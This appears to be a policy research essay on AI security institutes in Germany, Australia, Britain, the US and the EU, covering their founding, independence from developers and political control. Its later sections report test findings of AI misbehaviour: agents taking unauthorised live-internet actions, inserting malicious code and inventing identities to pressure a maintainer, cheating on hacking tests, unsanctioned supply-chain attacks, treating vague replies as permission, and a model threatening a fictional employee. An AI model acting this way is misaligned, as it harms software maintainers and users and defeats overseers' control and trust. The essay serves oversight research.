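On 8 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's announcement, Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI security institute. The council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, had assessed what advanced AI models meant for the country's cybersecurity, a government spokesman said (Știrile ProTV's *O ţară europeană va înfiinţa un institut pentru securitatea IA*). The institute opened in Berlin on 31 August as AISI Deutschland. At first it relies on two existing agencies: the BSI for attacks and misuse, and the Federal Network Agency for unintended failures, such as a medical AI that overlooks a tumour (dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*).

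Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, notes that the idea of a German institute gained wider attention through a debate about criminals using Mythos against the financial system. But Germany had already promised in Seoul in May 2024 to support such institutes. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a lobbying register entry dated March 2025, KIRA called for a German institute modeled on those abroad, more than a year before Mythos.

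The German government seemed in no hurry when it answered parliamentary questions in July 2025 (Bundesregierung, *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen*, 2025). Asked about a test in which an earlier Anthropic model threatened a fictional employee, it replied that it had no further information. Asked about a central testing body, it pointed to a future law on who would enforce the AI Act. It also described the Seoul plan for a network as open to research programmes and regulators as well as institutes, which left Germany room to take part without founding an institute.

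Something changed between July 2025 and June 2026. The table compares the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What it could best explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The British test result | Lobbyists cited it a month before the decision | Reports of the decision describe hidden software flaws, not the 32-step attack | Some of the urgency |
| Debate about Mythos | The decision came two months after the announcement, and the digital minister named the model | Calls for an institute were over a year old | The timing |
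| Imitation of Britain | The minister called the British institute a model | It had existed since 2023, and Germany had not copied it | The design |
| The Seoul pledge and the Network | The decision carries out the pledge | The pledge was two years old | Why the option was available |
| Contact with other institutes | Talks with the British and French institutes | The clearest reports of them date from August, after the decision | How the institute developed |
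| More cyberattacks | About 334,000 cybercrime cases in the previous year | This could equally have justified more police or a larger BSI | Political support |

Mythos better explains why Germany acted in June 2026 than the pledge or the British institute, both of which had existed for a long time by then. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted experts at Germany's planned institute to test new models such as Mythos quickly and advise the government on them, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. The German government did not at first get access to Mythos, according to the same report.

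This lack of access may have mattered more than how many steps Mythos completed. Britain could examine the model because it had an institute that Anthropic was willing to work with, while German ministers had to rely on what others told them. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* reported that the EU was also still seeking access to the most advanced models for cybersecurity tests, although Bloomberg had reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency would receive Mythos. The British evaluation therefore also showed why a government might want an institute, and it could have persuaded a German minister even if the model had failed at step 20.

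British influence is clearest in the institute's design. Bitkom wanted the German institute to resemble the British one as closely as possible, with a research mandate, no regulatory powers, and funding of €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. The government has not adopted the whole proposal, but it has given the institute a non-regulatory role. In a press release the day after the decision, Bitkom (2026) presented the institute as Germany catching up with countries such as Britain, the United States and France. That description sounds more like imitation than a response to a particular finding.

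Some evidence appeared too late to explain the council's decision to create a national institute. On 29 June, three weeks after that decision, KI Bundesverband's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026) called for such an institute to prepare Germany for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models had broken into real companies during tests also came after June, though they may have made the institute's opening in August seem more urgent.

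Most likely, the debate about Mythos led the government to carry out an existing idea, and Britain provided the design. The British test result contributed to the debate, but Anthropic's own claims might have been enough without it. Separating their effects would require the council's papers. A draft proposal from before 7 April would make Mythos a much less likely trigger, while a paper quoting the British figures would strengthen the case that the test influenced the decision.

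The prospect of joining the Network may have had some influence. Pralle and colleagues read joint statements with Britain and France as signs that the German institute is meant to join the growing network. The government also wanted to promote exchange with other countries, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). But it could do this through bilateral agreements. Better evidence would be advice to the council that Germany needed an institute to gain a seat in the Network, together with signs that the council would have postponed the decision without the Network.

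It is still unclear what will happen when the German institute itself discovers something alarming. Wählisch asks who could demand that a company fix the problem, when the institute would have to involve the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the European AI Office, and when it should inform the public. If the government settled these questions in advance, for example by requiring the responsible minister to respond within 30 days, researchers could also see more easily which findings changed policy.

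### Australia's institute, the Medicare breach and the planned law

The Australian government announced its AI safety institute in November 2025, seven months before an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The breach therefore cannot have led to the institute. It became public in September 2026 and may have contributed to the government's plan for AI legislation in 2027.

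Unlike a test, an incident of this kind cannot be dismissed by ministers as something that happened only in a simulation, and voters can understand it without knowing what a benchmark is. This one also happened in a public service for which the government is responsible. Australia's financial markets regulator had responded much more mildly to Mythos in public in April, when a spokesman said that it was watching the model's use closely with other regulators, according to watson.

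The breach therefore probably did more for the case for legislation than any single test result. This is a guess, because a government can work on a law for a long time before announcing it. To check it, researchers would have to find out when ministers first considered legislation and when they first heard of the breach, which may have been before September. If officials had written instructions for a bill in May, the breach could only have changed its contents or made it easier to pass.

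The text of a bill could also help show whether an incident or a test prompted it. A duty to report serious incidents quickly, or limits on what agents may do in government systems, would suggest that the drafters were responding to the Medicare breach. Detailed rules on capability elicitation would suggest that they had learned from testers. A general duty to manage risks would be weak evidence, since either an incident or a test could have led to it.

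Break-ins by AI agents abroad complicate the comparison, because Australian ministers knew about those too. The September appeal by Finland and Norway, which Australia supported, cited such cases. If ministers were responding to all the incidents, they might have planned a law even without a breach at home.

The Network made the difference only if Australian officials learned something from it that changed the bill. They might, for example, have learned of a rule for classifying agent incidents that members discussed in Seoul in July. Dated drafts could show whether the rule appeared only after the meeting, though the officials could also have learned it from the British institute under the memorandum of May 2026. New Zealand would be a useful comparison because it has a similar political system and is not a member. If it adopted the same rule at the same time, the Network was probably not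 the reason Australia did.

### Why incidents cannot replace tests

A test can also be an incident. In July 2026, agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. According to Wählisch, the institute had given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. Its staff discovered the problem, disclosed it and set out to change their testing practices. A government that tightened its rules after reading the report would be responding to both a test and an incident.

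A test can also make a later incident more influential. An official who had read about the 32-step attack would find it harder to treat a real break-in as a freak accident, and could ask the institute which other models were capable of the same thing. An incident may also lead cabinet members to read an old test report for the first time. Researchers who credit only the most recent event before a decision will miss these effects.

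For some dangers, governments would have to make decisions based on test results alone, without waiting for an incident. A break-in at a health portal may be serious but still leave time to improve the defences, while the first incident with an AI-designed pathogen could kill a large number of people.

The reaction to Mythos shows that governments will act on a warning before a disaster, at least when the action is easy. They called meetings, warned banks and, in Germany, formed an institute from parts of two existing agencies. None of this required a developer to delay a product. If a government ordered a delay because of a test result, before any incident, that would be much stronger evidence of what institutes can achieve.

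## Independence from AI developers

A government would need to trust a foreign institute to delay a product because of its test. That trust is harder to establish if the institute needed the developer's permission to test the model, as most of the Network's members would for an unreleased American model. An institute that depends on a developer for access may avoid offending it, so other governments may take the institute's findings less seriously.

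### What to check

An institute can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. At least six things can be checked separately:

- Access. Can the institute demand a model by law, or does it have to ask?
- Money. Do developers pay for any of its work?
- Staff. Where did its employees work before, do they still own shares in a developer, and where do they go next?
- Tests. Who decides what the institute tests and how?
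- Publication. Can a developer stop, delay or edit a report?
- Disagreement. What can a developer do if it rejects a finding?

The table compares four members. The budgets come from Araujo and colleagues and were current in 2024.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By agreement | By agreement | By law since August 2026 | By agreement |
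| Money | £100 million until 2030 | $10 million for 2024–25 | €46.5 million to set up | $37 million to set up, in 2022 |
| Staff | Several leaders came from developers | At least one leader came from a developer | Officials and specialists hired by the European Commission | Researchers at a university-based centre |
| Tests | Builds many of its own | Builds its own, partly with companies | Chooses them under the AI Act | Builds its own and leads joint tests |
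| Publication | Names developers in critical reports | Names developers | Must protect trade secrets | Left models unnamed in the later joint tests |
| Disagreement | Developer can refuse further access | Developer can refuse further access | Developer can go to court, but risks a fine | Developer can refuse further access |

Taxpayers provide the core budget of all four, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, being paid by AI developers. Credit rating agencies show how serious that kind of conflict can be. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged the companies it rated. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began charging them in 1974.

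Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers of the UK AI Security Institute's fund for outside research on alignment, which had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute. The fund doesn't pay the people who test Anthropic's models. But a developer that helps fund the institute's grants could also show its displeasure by withdrawing that money.

Staffing is a harder problem, because few people know how to test the most advanced models and many of them learned it at a developer. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer in 2024, came from OpenAI. The American institute's first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI too. Former employees know where a company's safeguards are likely to be weak, so a rule against hiring them could make the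 tests worse. Knowing whether they still own shares would be more useful, since an employee of a private company may leave with a stake that is valuable but hard to sell.

Institutes are freest to choose their tests when they examine open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart assessed one of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3, and found it worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. They didn't depend on its developer's goodwill for future work as they do on OpenAI's. A sceptical reader might therefore suspect that institutes are franker about companies that have never given them access.

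### What the access agreements leave open

The American institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST announced that the institute would have access to major new models before and after their public release, and would research with the companies how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

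NIST published only a summary of the memoranda. The summary doesn't specify which models are "major", how long before release the institute would receive them, or whether a company could read a report before publication. It also doesn't mention any duty for developers to wait for the results or act on them. A developer that handed over a model ten days before launch would have kept its promise, although the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most risks.

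Several developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 that governments should be able to test models before release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute such access.

Later agreements have covered more companies and subjects, but they are still voluntary. When the US Department of Commerce turned its institute into CAISI in June 2025, it told the new centre to make voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025, AISI also described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models as voluntary. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December. In May 2026, it announced a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI.

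The British government also wants other things from these companies. Its memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 dealt largely with investment and AI in public services. Even if a developer never complains, an institute's director might know that another part of the government hopes the company will build a data centre.

Voluntary access also limits what an institute can tell the rest of the Network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may withhold information from an institute if it passes on too much and cannot compel them to cooperate. She sorts information by how risky it is to share:

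| Advice | Examples | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, software, definitions of an AI incident | Useful to others and reveals little about any company |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, and results on a model after its release | Could help attackers or annoy the developer |
| Do not share with the whole Network for now | Results on a model before its release, access to the model | Could leak to competitors or hostile states |

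Thurnherr's advice is sensible for an institute that wants to keep its access, but it keeps the most valuable information from most of the members. Suppose AISI finds in May that a model due out in June can break into hospital networks. Kenya and Australia would gain most from hearing this in May, when hospitals could still prepare. Under her scheme, AISI would at most tell a few trusted allies. She accepts that this could change if the institutes gained the power to demand information.

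### The European AI Office's legal powers

The European AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act allows the Commission, which acts through the Office, to put increasing pressure on a developer:

1. It can request documents and information.
2. If these don't show whether the developer complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It first has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code.
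3. It can ask the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

A developer that dislikes a finding by the EU AI Office cannot simply end the relationship. It can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, so the Office needs evidence that judges will accept. This should encourage careful testing, but may also make the Office slow to accuse developers.

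Legal powers do not guarantee early access. The AI Act applies to models that developers place on the European market, so the Office probably could not demand access to a model before its developer offered it there. The new powers would therefore help the EU most after a release, and a developer could release a model in Europe later than elsewhere or not at all. In the spring of 2026, before the Office could enforce anything, Britain had tested Mythos Preview by agreement while the EU was still asking for access to the most advanced models.

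The Office may also publish less than AISI does. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and confidential information, and a regulator preparing a case has reasons not to publish its evidence. Foreign governments could get better-founded decisions from the Office but more detailed test results from AISI. Enforcement began only four months ago, so there is little experience to judge this by.

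### From dependence to distrust

The case against voluntary access has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An institute without legal powers needs developers to keep giving it models.
2. A developer may give it less access after a damaging report.
3. The institute therefore softens, delays or withholds some damaging findings.
4. This makes its findings less informative.
5. Other governments therefore discount them.

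The first premise is true for closed models before release. After release, an institute can buy access like any other customer, but it usually has to test the model with safeguards on and without seeing all of the model's reasoning.

The second premise is less certain, because developers also need the institutes. They get free testing by specialists, some of whom can consult intelligence agencies about weapons and cyberattacks. A company that shut out a government institute after a bad report would look as if it were hiding something, and would strengthen the case for compulsory testing. The threat to limit access is more credible if the developer does so quietly, for instance by sending models a week later than before.

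An institute could become cautious even if no developer has threatened it, because its managers imagine a threat. They might move an awkward result to an appendix or spend another month checking it. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, since careful scientists do the same things for good reasons.

Caution does not reduce the value of every finding equally. Suppose that 30 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that an institute's tests raise an alarm for 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. An open institute publishes every alarm, while a cautious one withholds half of them at random. With these invented numbers, another government should estimate the chance that a model is dangerous as follows:

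| What the institute does | Open institute | Cautious institute |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a warning | 79% | 79% |
| Tests the model and publishes no warning | 5% | 20% |

A warning from the cautious institute is as reliable as one from the open institute, because the cautious institute withholds true and false alarms in the same proportion. If it withheld mainly the doubtful ones, its warnings would be more reliable. But a model that it tested without publishing a warning is more than four times as likely to be dangerous as one that the open institute passed. Other governments should therefore believe a dependent institute's criticism of a developer, but be more sceptical of its reassurances.

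Governments have shown little sign so far of discounting British findings. Germans who wanted their own institute quoted AISI's test of Mythos Preview as authoritative, and their government copied much of AISI's design. But AISI's finding was a warning, which even someone who doubted its independence should have believed. It would be stronger evidence of trust if a foreign ministry approved a model because AISI had found nothing wrong with it.

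### Regulatory capture

Economists and political scientists have long studied regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the industry it oversees. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries seek regulation that benefits them, for example by keeping competitors out. A company may gain millions from a favourable rule that costs each consumer a few cents, so it has a much stronger reason to lobby than any consumer does.

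An AI safety institute has less to offer developers than Stigler's regulators had to offer industry, because it can't grant licences or exclude competitors. It can still give a developer a favourable report to show to customers and legislators. Araujo and colleagues describe a related concern, that a comfortable voluntary relationship with developers could make governments less willing to regulate effectively. Developers would then benefit even if every test result were accurate.

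Capture can also happen without anyone intending it. James Kwak calls it "cultural capture" when regulators adopt an industry's way of thinking because they admire its people, share their background and meet them often. AI safety institutes look vulnerable to this. A tester who used to work at a developer and speaks to its engineers every week may come to see each failure as a bug the company will soon fix, and not ask whether it should have released the model.

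Other scholars think that people diagnose capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask for evidence that industry actually moved policy away from the public interest. By that standard, the presence of former OpenAI staff at AISI is a reason to look for capture but is not evidence of it. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai surveyed inspectors of Australian nursing homes and found that identifying with the industry, sympathising with its problems and being lenient were separate things, so an inspector could understand a manager's difficulties and still enforce the rules.

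Close relations with developers also give institutes knowledge that outsiders lack. Developers can switch off a model's safeguards for testers, show them its private reasoning and explain strange results. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes are better placed to work with companies if other agencies do the regulating, and they recommend transparency to protect against capture. They also see a case for combining expertise and regulation in one agency, which might write better rules.

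An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers a way to keep the access and reduce the risk. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to wrongly report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

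AI safety institutes already have public funding, but developers still choose who gets to test their unreleased models. The Network could have a second institute repeat a random tenth of AISI's tests. This would give AISI a reason not to soften its results and foreign governments a reason to trust the tests that weren't repeated. Developers would have to agree to give the second institute access, which the public agreements don't oblige them to do.

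### The report on GPT-6 Astra

The best available evidence on whether an institute is too cautious is its published criticism of developers that gave it access. AISI's reports used to be rather discreet. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested and that protection varied between companies. The department did not say which companies had weaker protection, and it spoke of "huge strides".

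AISI was much more specific in 2026. On 21 July it reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two weeks later AISI disclosed the incident in which agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the real internet. AISI said it counted 19 such actions in 122 runs, which tested seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) names the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5.

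OpenAI states that its model was responsible for only two of the 19 events and that it heard about the incident on 3 August, a day before the disclosure. That would have left little time to negotiate over the wording. AISI also had to admit its own mistakes, which makes it more credible. But this also makes the disclosure a less clear test of its independence, because the institute would have looked much worse if someone else had revealed the incident.

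AISI then designed a new test to see whether other models would behave in the same way. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes how the testers gave models from OpenAI a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so the test could not harm real systems. The testers watched for whether the models would, without being asked, attempt a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target uses.

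GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Some runs ended before the model could finish, so longer tests might have produced higher rates.

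In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. This fell to 4 of 49 when AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Although OpenAI could reasonably argue that vague instructions caused most of the attacks, a customer's instructions may be just as vague, and 4 attacks in 49 runs with clear instructions is still a serious result.

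In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always received the same automated reply, to use its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44 per cent of runs.

Souly and colleagues think the main weakness of their test is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Astra sometimes cited such signs as a reason for attacking, but it was not always right about them. It once dismissed a string as fake for having 63 characters, when the string had 64.

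OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* was more favourable, reporting that Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful or unauthorised actions in browsing and office work. Both results could be true, because a model may handle a customer's files safely but still act unsafely in a hacking contest. It therefore matters who chooses the tests, because a government that relied only on the company's browsing and office tests would have expected Astra to be an improvement on its predecessor.

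This work required access that ordinary customers do not have. AISI tested Astra before its public release and without the filters, and it could read the model's full private reasoning. This supports the argument that close relations with developers produce better knowledge, but it also means AISI had a lot of access to lose.

AISI was subject to another kind of industry influence. Its testers ran the simulation with a version of Petri, a tool that Anthropic researchers had released, and mainly used an Anthropic model to simulate the environment. Kai Fronsdal, one of the report's authors, was also the lead author of the paper on Petri. There is no sign that this biased the result, and researchers checked the AI graders' work. But OpenAI could object that a competitor's technology helped produce a damaging finding about its product. AISI could respond by repeating the test with a model from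 a third company.

### What publication proves

The Astra report shows that AISI can publish a damaging finding about a named model whose developer, OpenAI, gave it early access. Either OpenAI had no veto or it chose not to use one. Both possibilities are good for AISI's credibility, but AISI would be independent only if OpenAI had no veto, and the published test results don't show whether it had one.

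OpenAI also had reasons to tolerate the report. It could point out that its filters were off during the test, and it had already included results from earlier versions of the test in its system card, the safety document released with the model. A company that has recently had serious security incidents may gain more from appearing open than it loses from one bad result.

OpenAI continued to give AISI access after the September report, providing another unreleased model within about two months. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). AISI admitted that an error in its set-up had given the models a better starting position than it intended. OpenAI responded that AISI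 had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

This is evidence against the second premise, that developers punish institutes that criticize them, although it comes from one company over a few months. AISI lost early access to American models in 2026 because the American government objected, apparently not because of a damaging report.

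The timing of the reports is less encouraging. For several models that AISI tested before release, it published its full results only afterwards:

| Model | Public release | AISI's report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days |
| OpenAI o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 days |
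| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | About two weeks |

AISI may have needed the time to check its results, and it published the first two reports jointly with the American institute. Whatever the reason, on the day of release other governments have to rely mostly on the developer's summary of AISI's findings. They can use the full report to warn banks or update their defences, but it comes too late for them to ask for a delay.

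Published reports also cannot show how many damaging results, beyond those released, AISI has softened or withheld, if any. A public register of every model AISI tests, with the date and subject of each test, would help, even if AISI could add entries only after a model's release. If the register listed 30 models and AISI had published results for only 12, other governments would know which 18 to ask about.

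## Control of the institutes by their own governments

A government can limit its own institute more directly than any developer can, because it sets the budget, appoints the director and decides what the institute is for. The British AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of a ministry, and a minister renamed it in a speech. The institute also wants to shape policymaking around the world. But if ministers decide what the institutes may study and which models they may see, national policy may shape the Network more than the reverse.

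### Three changes of name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He argued in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the change matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. Ten days later, he told the chair of a parliamentary committee in *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

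Most changes to the institute's mandate were minor. Kyle left bias and freedom of speech to other programmes in his department. He gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, and told it to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

The testing itself changed little, since the institute had already been checking whether models could help with cyberattacks or dangerous chemistry and biology, and whether they could act on their own. Kyle kept autonomous behaviour in the remit, warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute later published a large study in the journal *Science* on how AI models persuade people, although persuasion is not an obvious security subject.

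The change in the United States went further. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in June his administration turned the American institute into CAISI. According to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that these would no longer limit innovators.

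CAISI still had to test models for national security risks and make voluntary agreements with developers. It also had to evaluate the AI systems of "adversary" countries, the problems of adopting foreign systems, and the state of international competition. Capacity Media also cites a report in *Wired* that the institute's staff were told earlier that year to prioritise reducing ideological bias in the systems they evaluated. That instruction apparently came from the American administration, whereas Kyle told British testers to leave bias alone.

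The new mandate affected which models CAISI tested and what it tested them for. In September 2025 NIST announced that CAISI had compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones and found that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The Network's joint reports, by contrast, explicitly avoid ranking models. CAISI's work on methods seems to have changed less, since its draft on benchmark testing became the main source for the Network's best practice document.

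*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, presents the British and American changes as part of the same move from safety towards security. The two mandates are less alike than the names suggest, because only the American one includes helping domestic industry compete.

The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, six months after the US institute did. The UK government said that the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and that public trust was vital to the adoption of AI. The membership stayed the same, but the joint work narrowed. Both joint texts the members have published since the renaming are about measurement and testing, whereas at the launch they had also set out to work on synthetic content and risk assessment.

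No member appears to have said publicly that the new name was a concession to Washington. A simpler explanation is that "safety institutes" no longer described the members, although five of the ten (Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea and Singapore) still used the word "safety". Australia had chosen it only two weeks before the British government announced the Network's new name. The members that had dropped it included the United States, which hosted the meeting, and Britain, which became coordinator there.

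This makes it likely that politics played some part. The members had also spent a year finding out how hard it is to measure what AI models can do, so they may have had good scientific reasons for the new name. Minutes showing who proposed the name, and when, would help settle the question. If a British tester had suggested it in January 2025, before either government renamed its institute, the political explanation would look much weaker.

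### The American absence from the third joint test

The United States co-led the first joint test, two months before Trump took office, but had a smaller role in the second, in February 2025. It was not listed as a participant in the third, which the members published in July, a month after the US institute was renamed CAISI. One political interpretation is that the new administration did not want its testers spending time on an international safety exercise.

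CAISI's mandate cannot fully explain why the Americans were not listed for either the language or the cybersecurity tests in July. Fraud tests in Hindi or Telugu had little to do with American competitiveness, but the cybersecurity tests fitted the mandate almost perfectly. If the Americans had stayed away because of the subject, we would expect them to have skipped only the language tests, which is roughly what they had done in February.

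Disruption may explain the American institute's absence better than hostility does. The members had to prepare the test in the first half of 2025, when the institute's future was uncertain and its staff had to adjust to new priorities. It may have had nobody to spare. CAISI hosted the whole Network five months later, so the absence was not the start of a withdrawal.

Either way, a change of government in one country probably affected who took part in a technical exercise. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could ask CAISI's staff whether they had wanted to join and whether someone had refused permission.

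### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut foreigners off from American models by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 then returned worldwide. Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that the government had approved.

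A minister told the House of Lords that the British institute had been able to examine both models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described such voluntary access as Britain's window into the development of advanced AI, Sandle reported for Reuters.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no reason. In its announcement, quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to expand access at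 home and abroad.

The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent review of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays Financial Times reporting. After the launch, some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation.

A committee of MPs also wanted evidence from the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee's request for a meeting, which was not about Mythos, had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

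In a letter to Byrne that month, de Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it, and that the institute spoke daily with Anthropic and other companies. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes his claim that "trusted relationships" allowed the institute to test "a range of models" that represented jumps in capability across the industry. He worded this carefully, since a range of models need not include the one that ministers are most worried about.

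On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. But the British government said publicly that its institute still worked closely with the Americans and with both companies.

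The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had met Trump in New York two days before the report and used the trip to propose a leading role for the British institute in AI safety and regulation.

The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan said in a speech in London that the government had been working with the United States "to retain" the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as confirming that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

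Narayan's example did not show that OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies Politico had named, were sharing their models again, because Gemini is a Google model. Better evidence came on 1 December, when the institute published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested before release. It remains unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph. It lasted at least 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

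### Ban or order of review

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls the American measure a ban, while CNA describes a request to hold models until a US review. The practical difference depends on how long the review takes. If a company has a model ready for testing 30 days before release and American reviewers need 20 days, British testers still have ten. If the Americans need all 30 days, the request has the same effect as a ban on pre-release testing by the British.

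The accounts also disagree about whether the policy was new. The senior official told Politico that it had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's report, called it a change of policy. The British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, which seems to support Bloomberg, but a standing policy could also have allowed that test. Three readings are possible:

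| Reading | Mythos 5.1 withheld | GPT-6 Astra tested before release | The official's claim about every new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on British pre-release testing | Fits | Fits only if the ban came later | Does not fit |
| American review first, partners afterwards | Fits if the review was unfinished at launch | Fits if the Americans had already reviewed Astra | Fits |
| Restriction on Mythos models only, left over from June | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |

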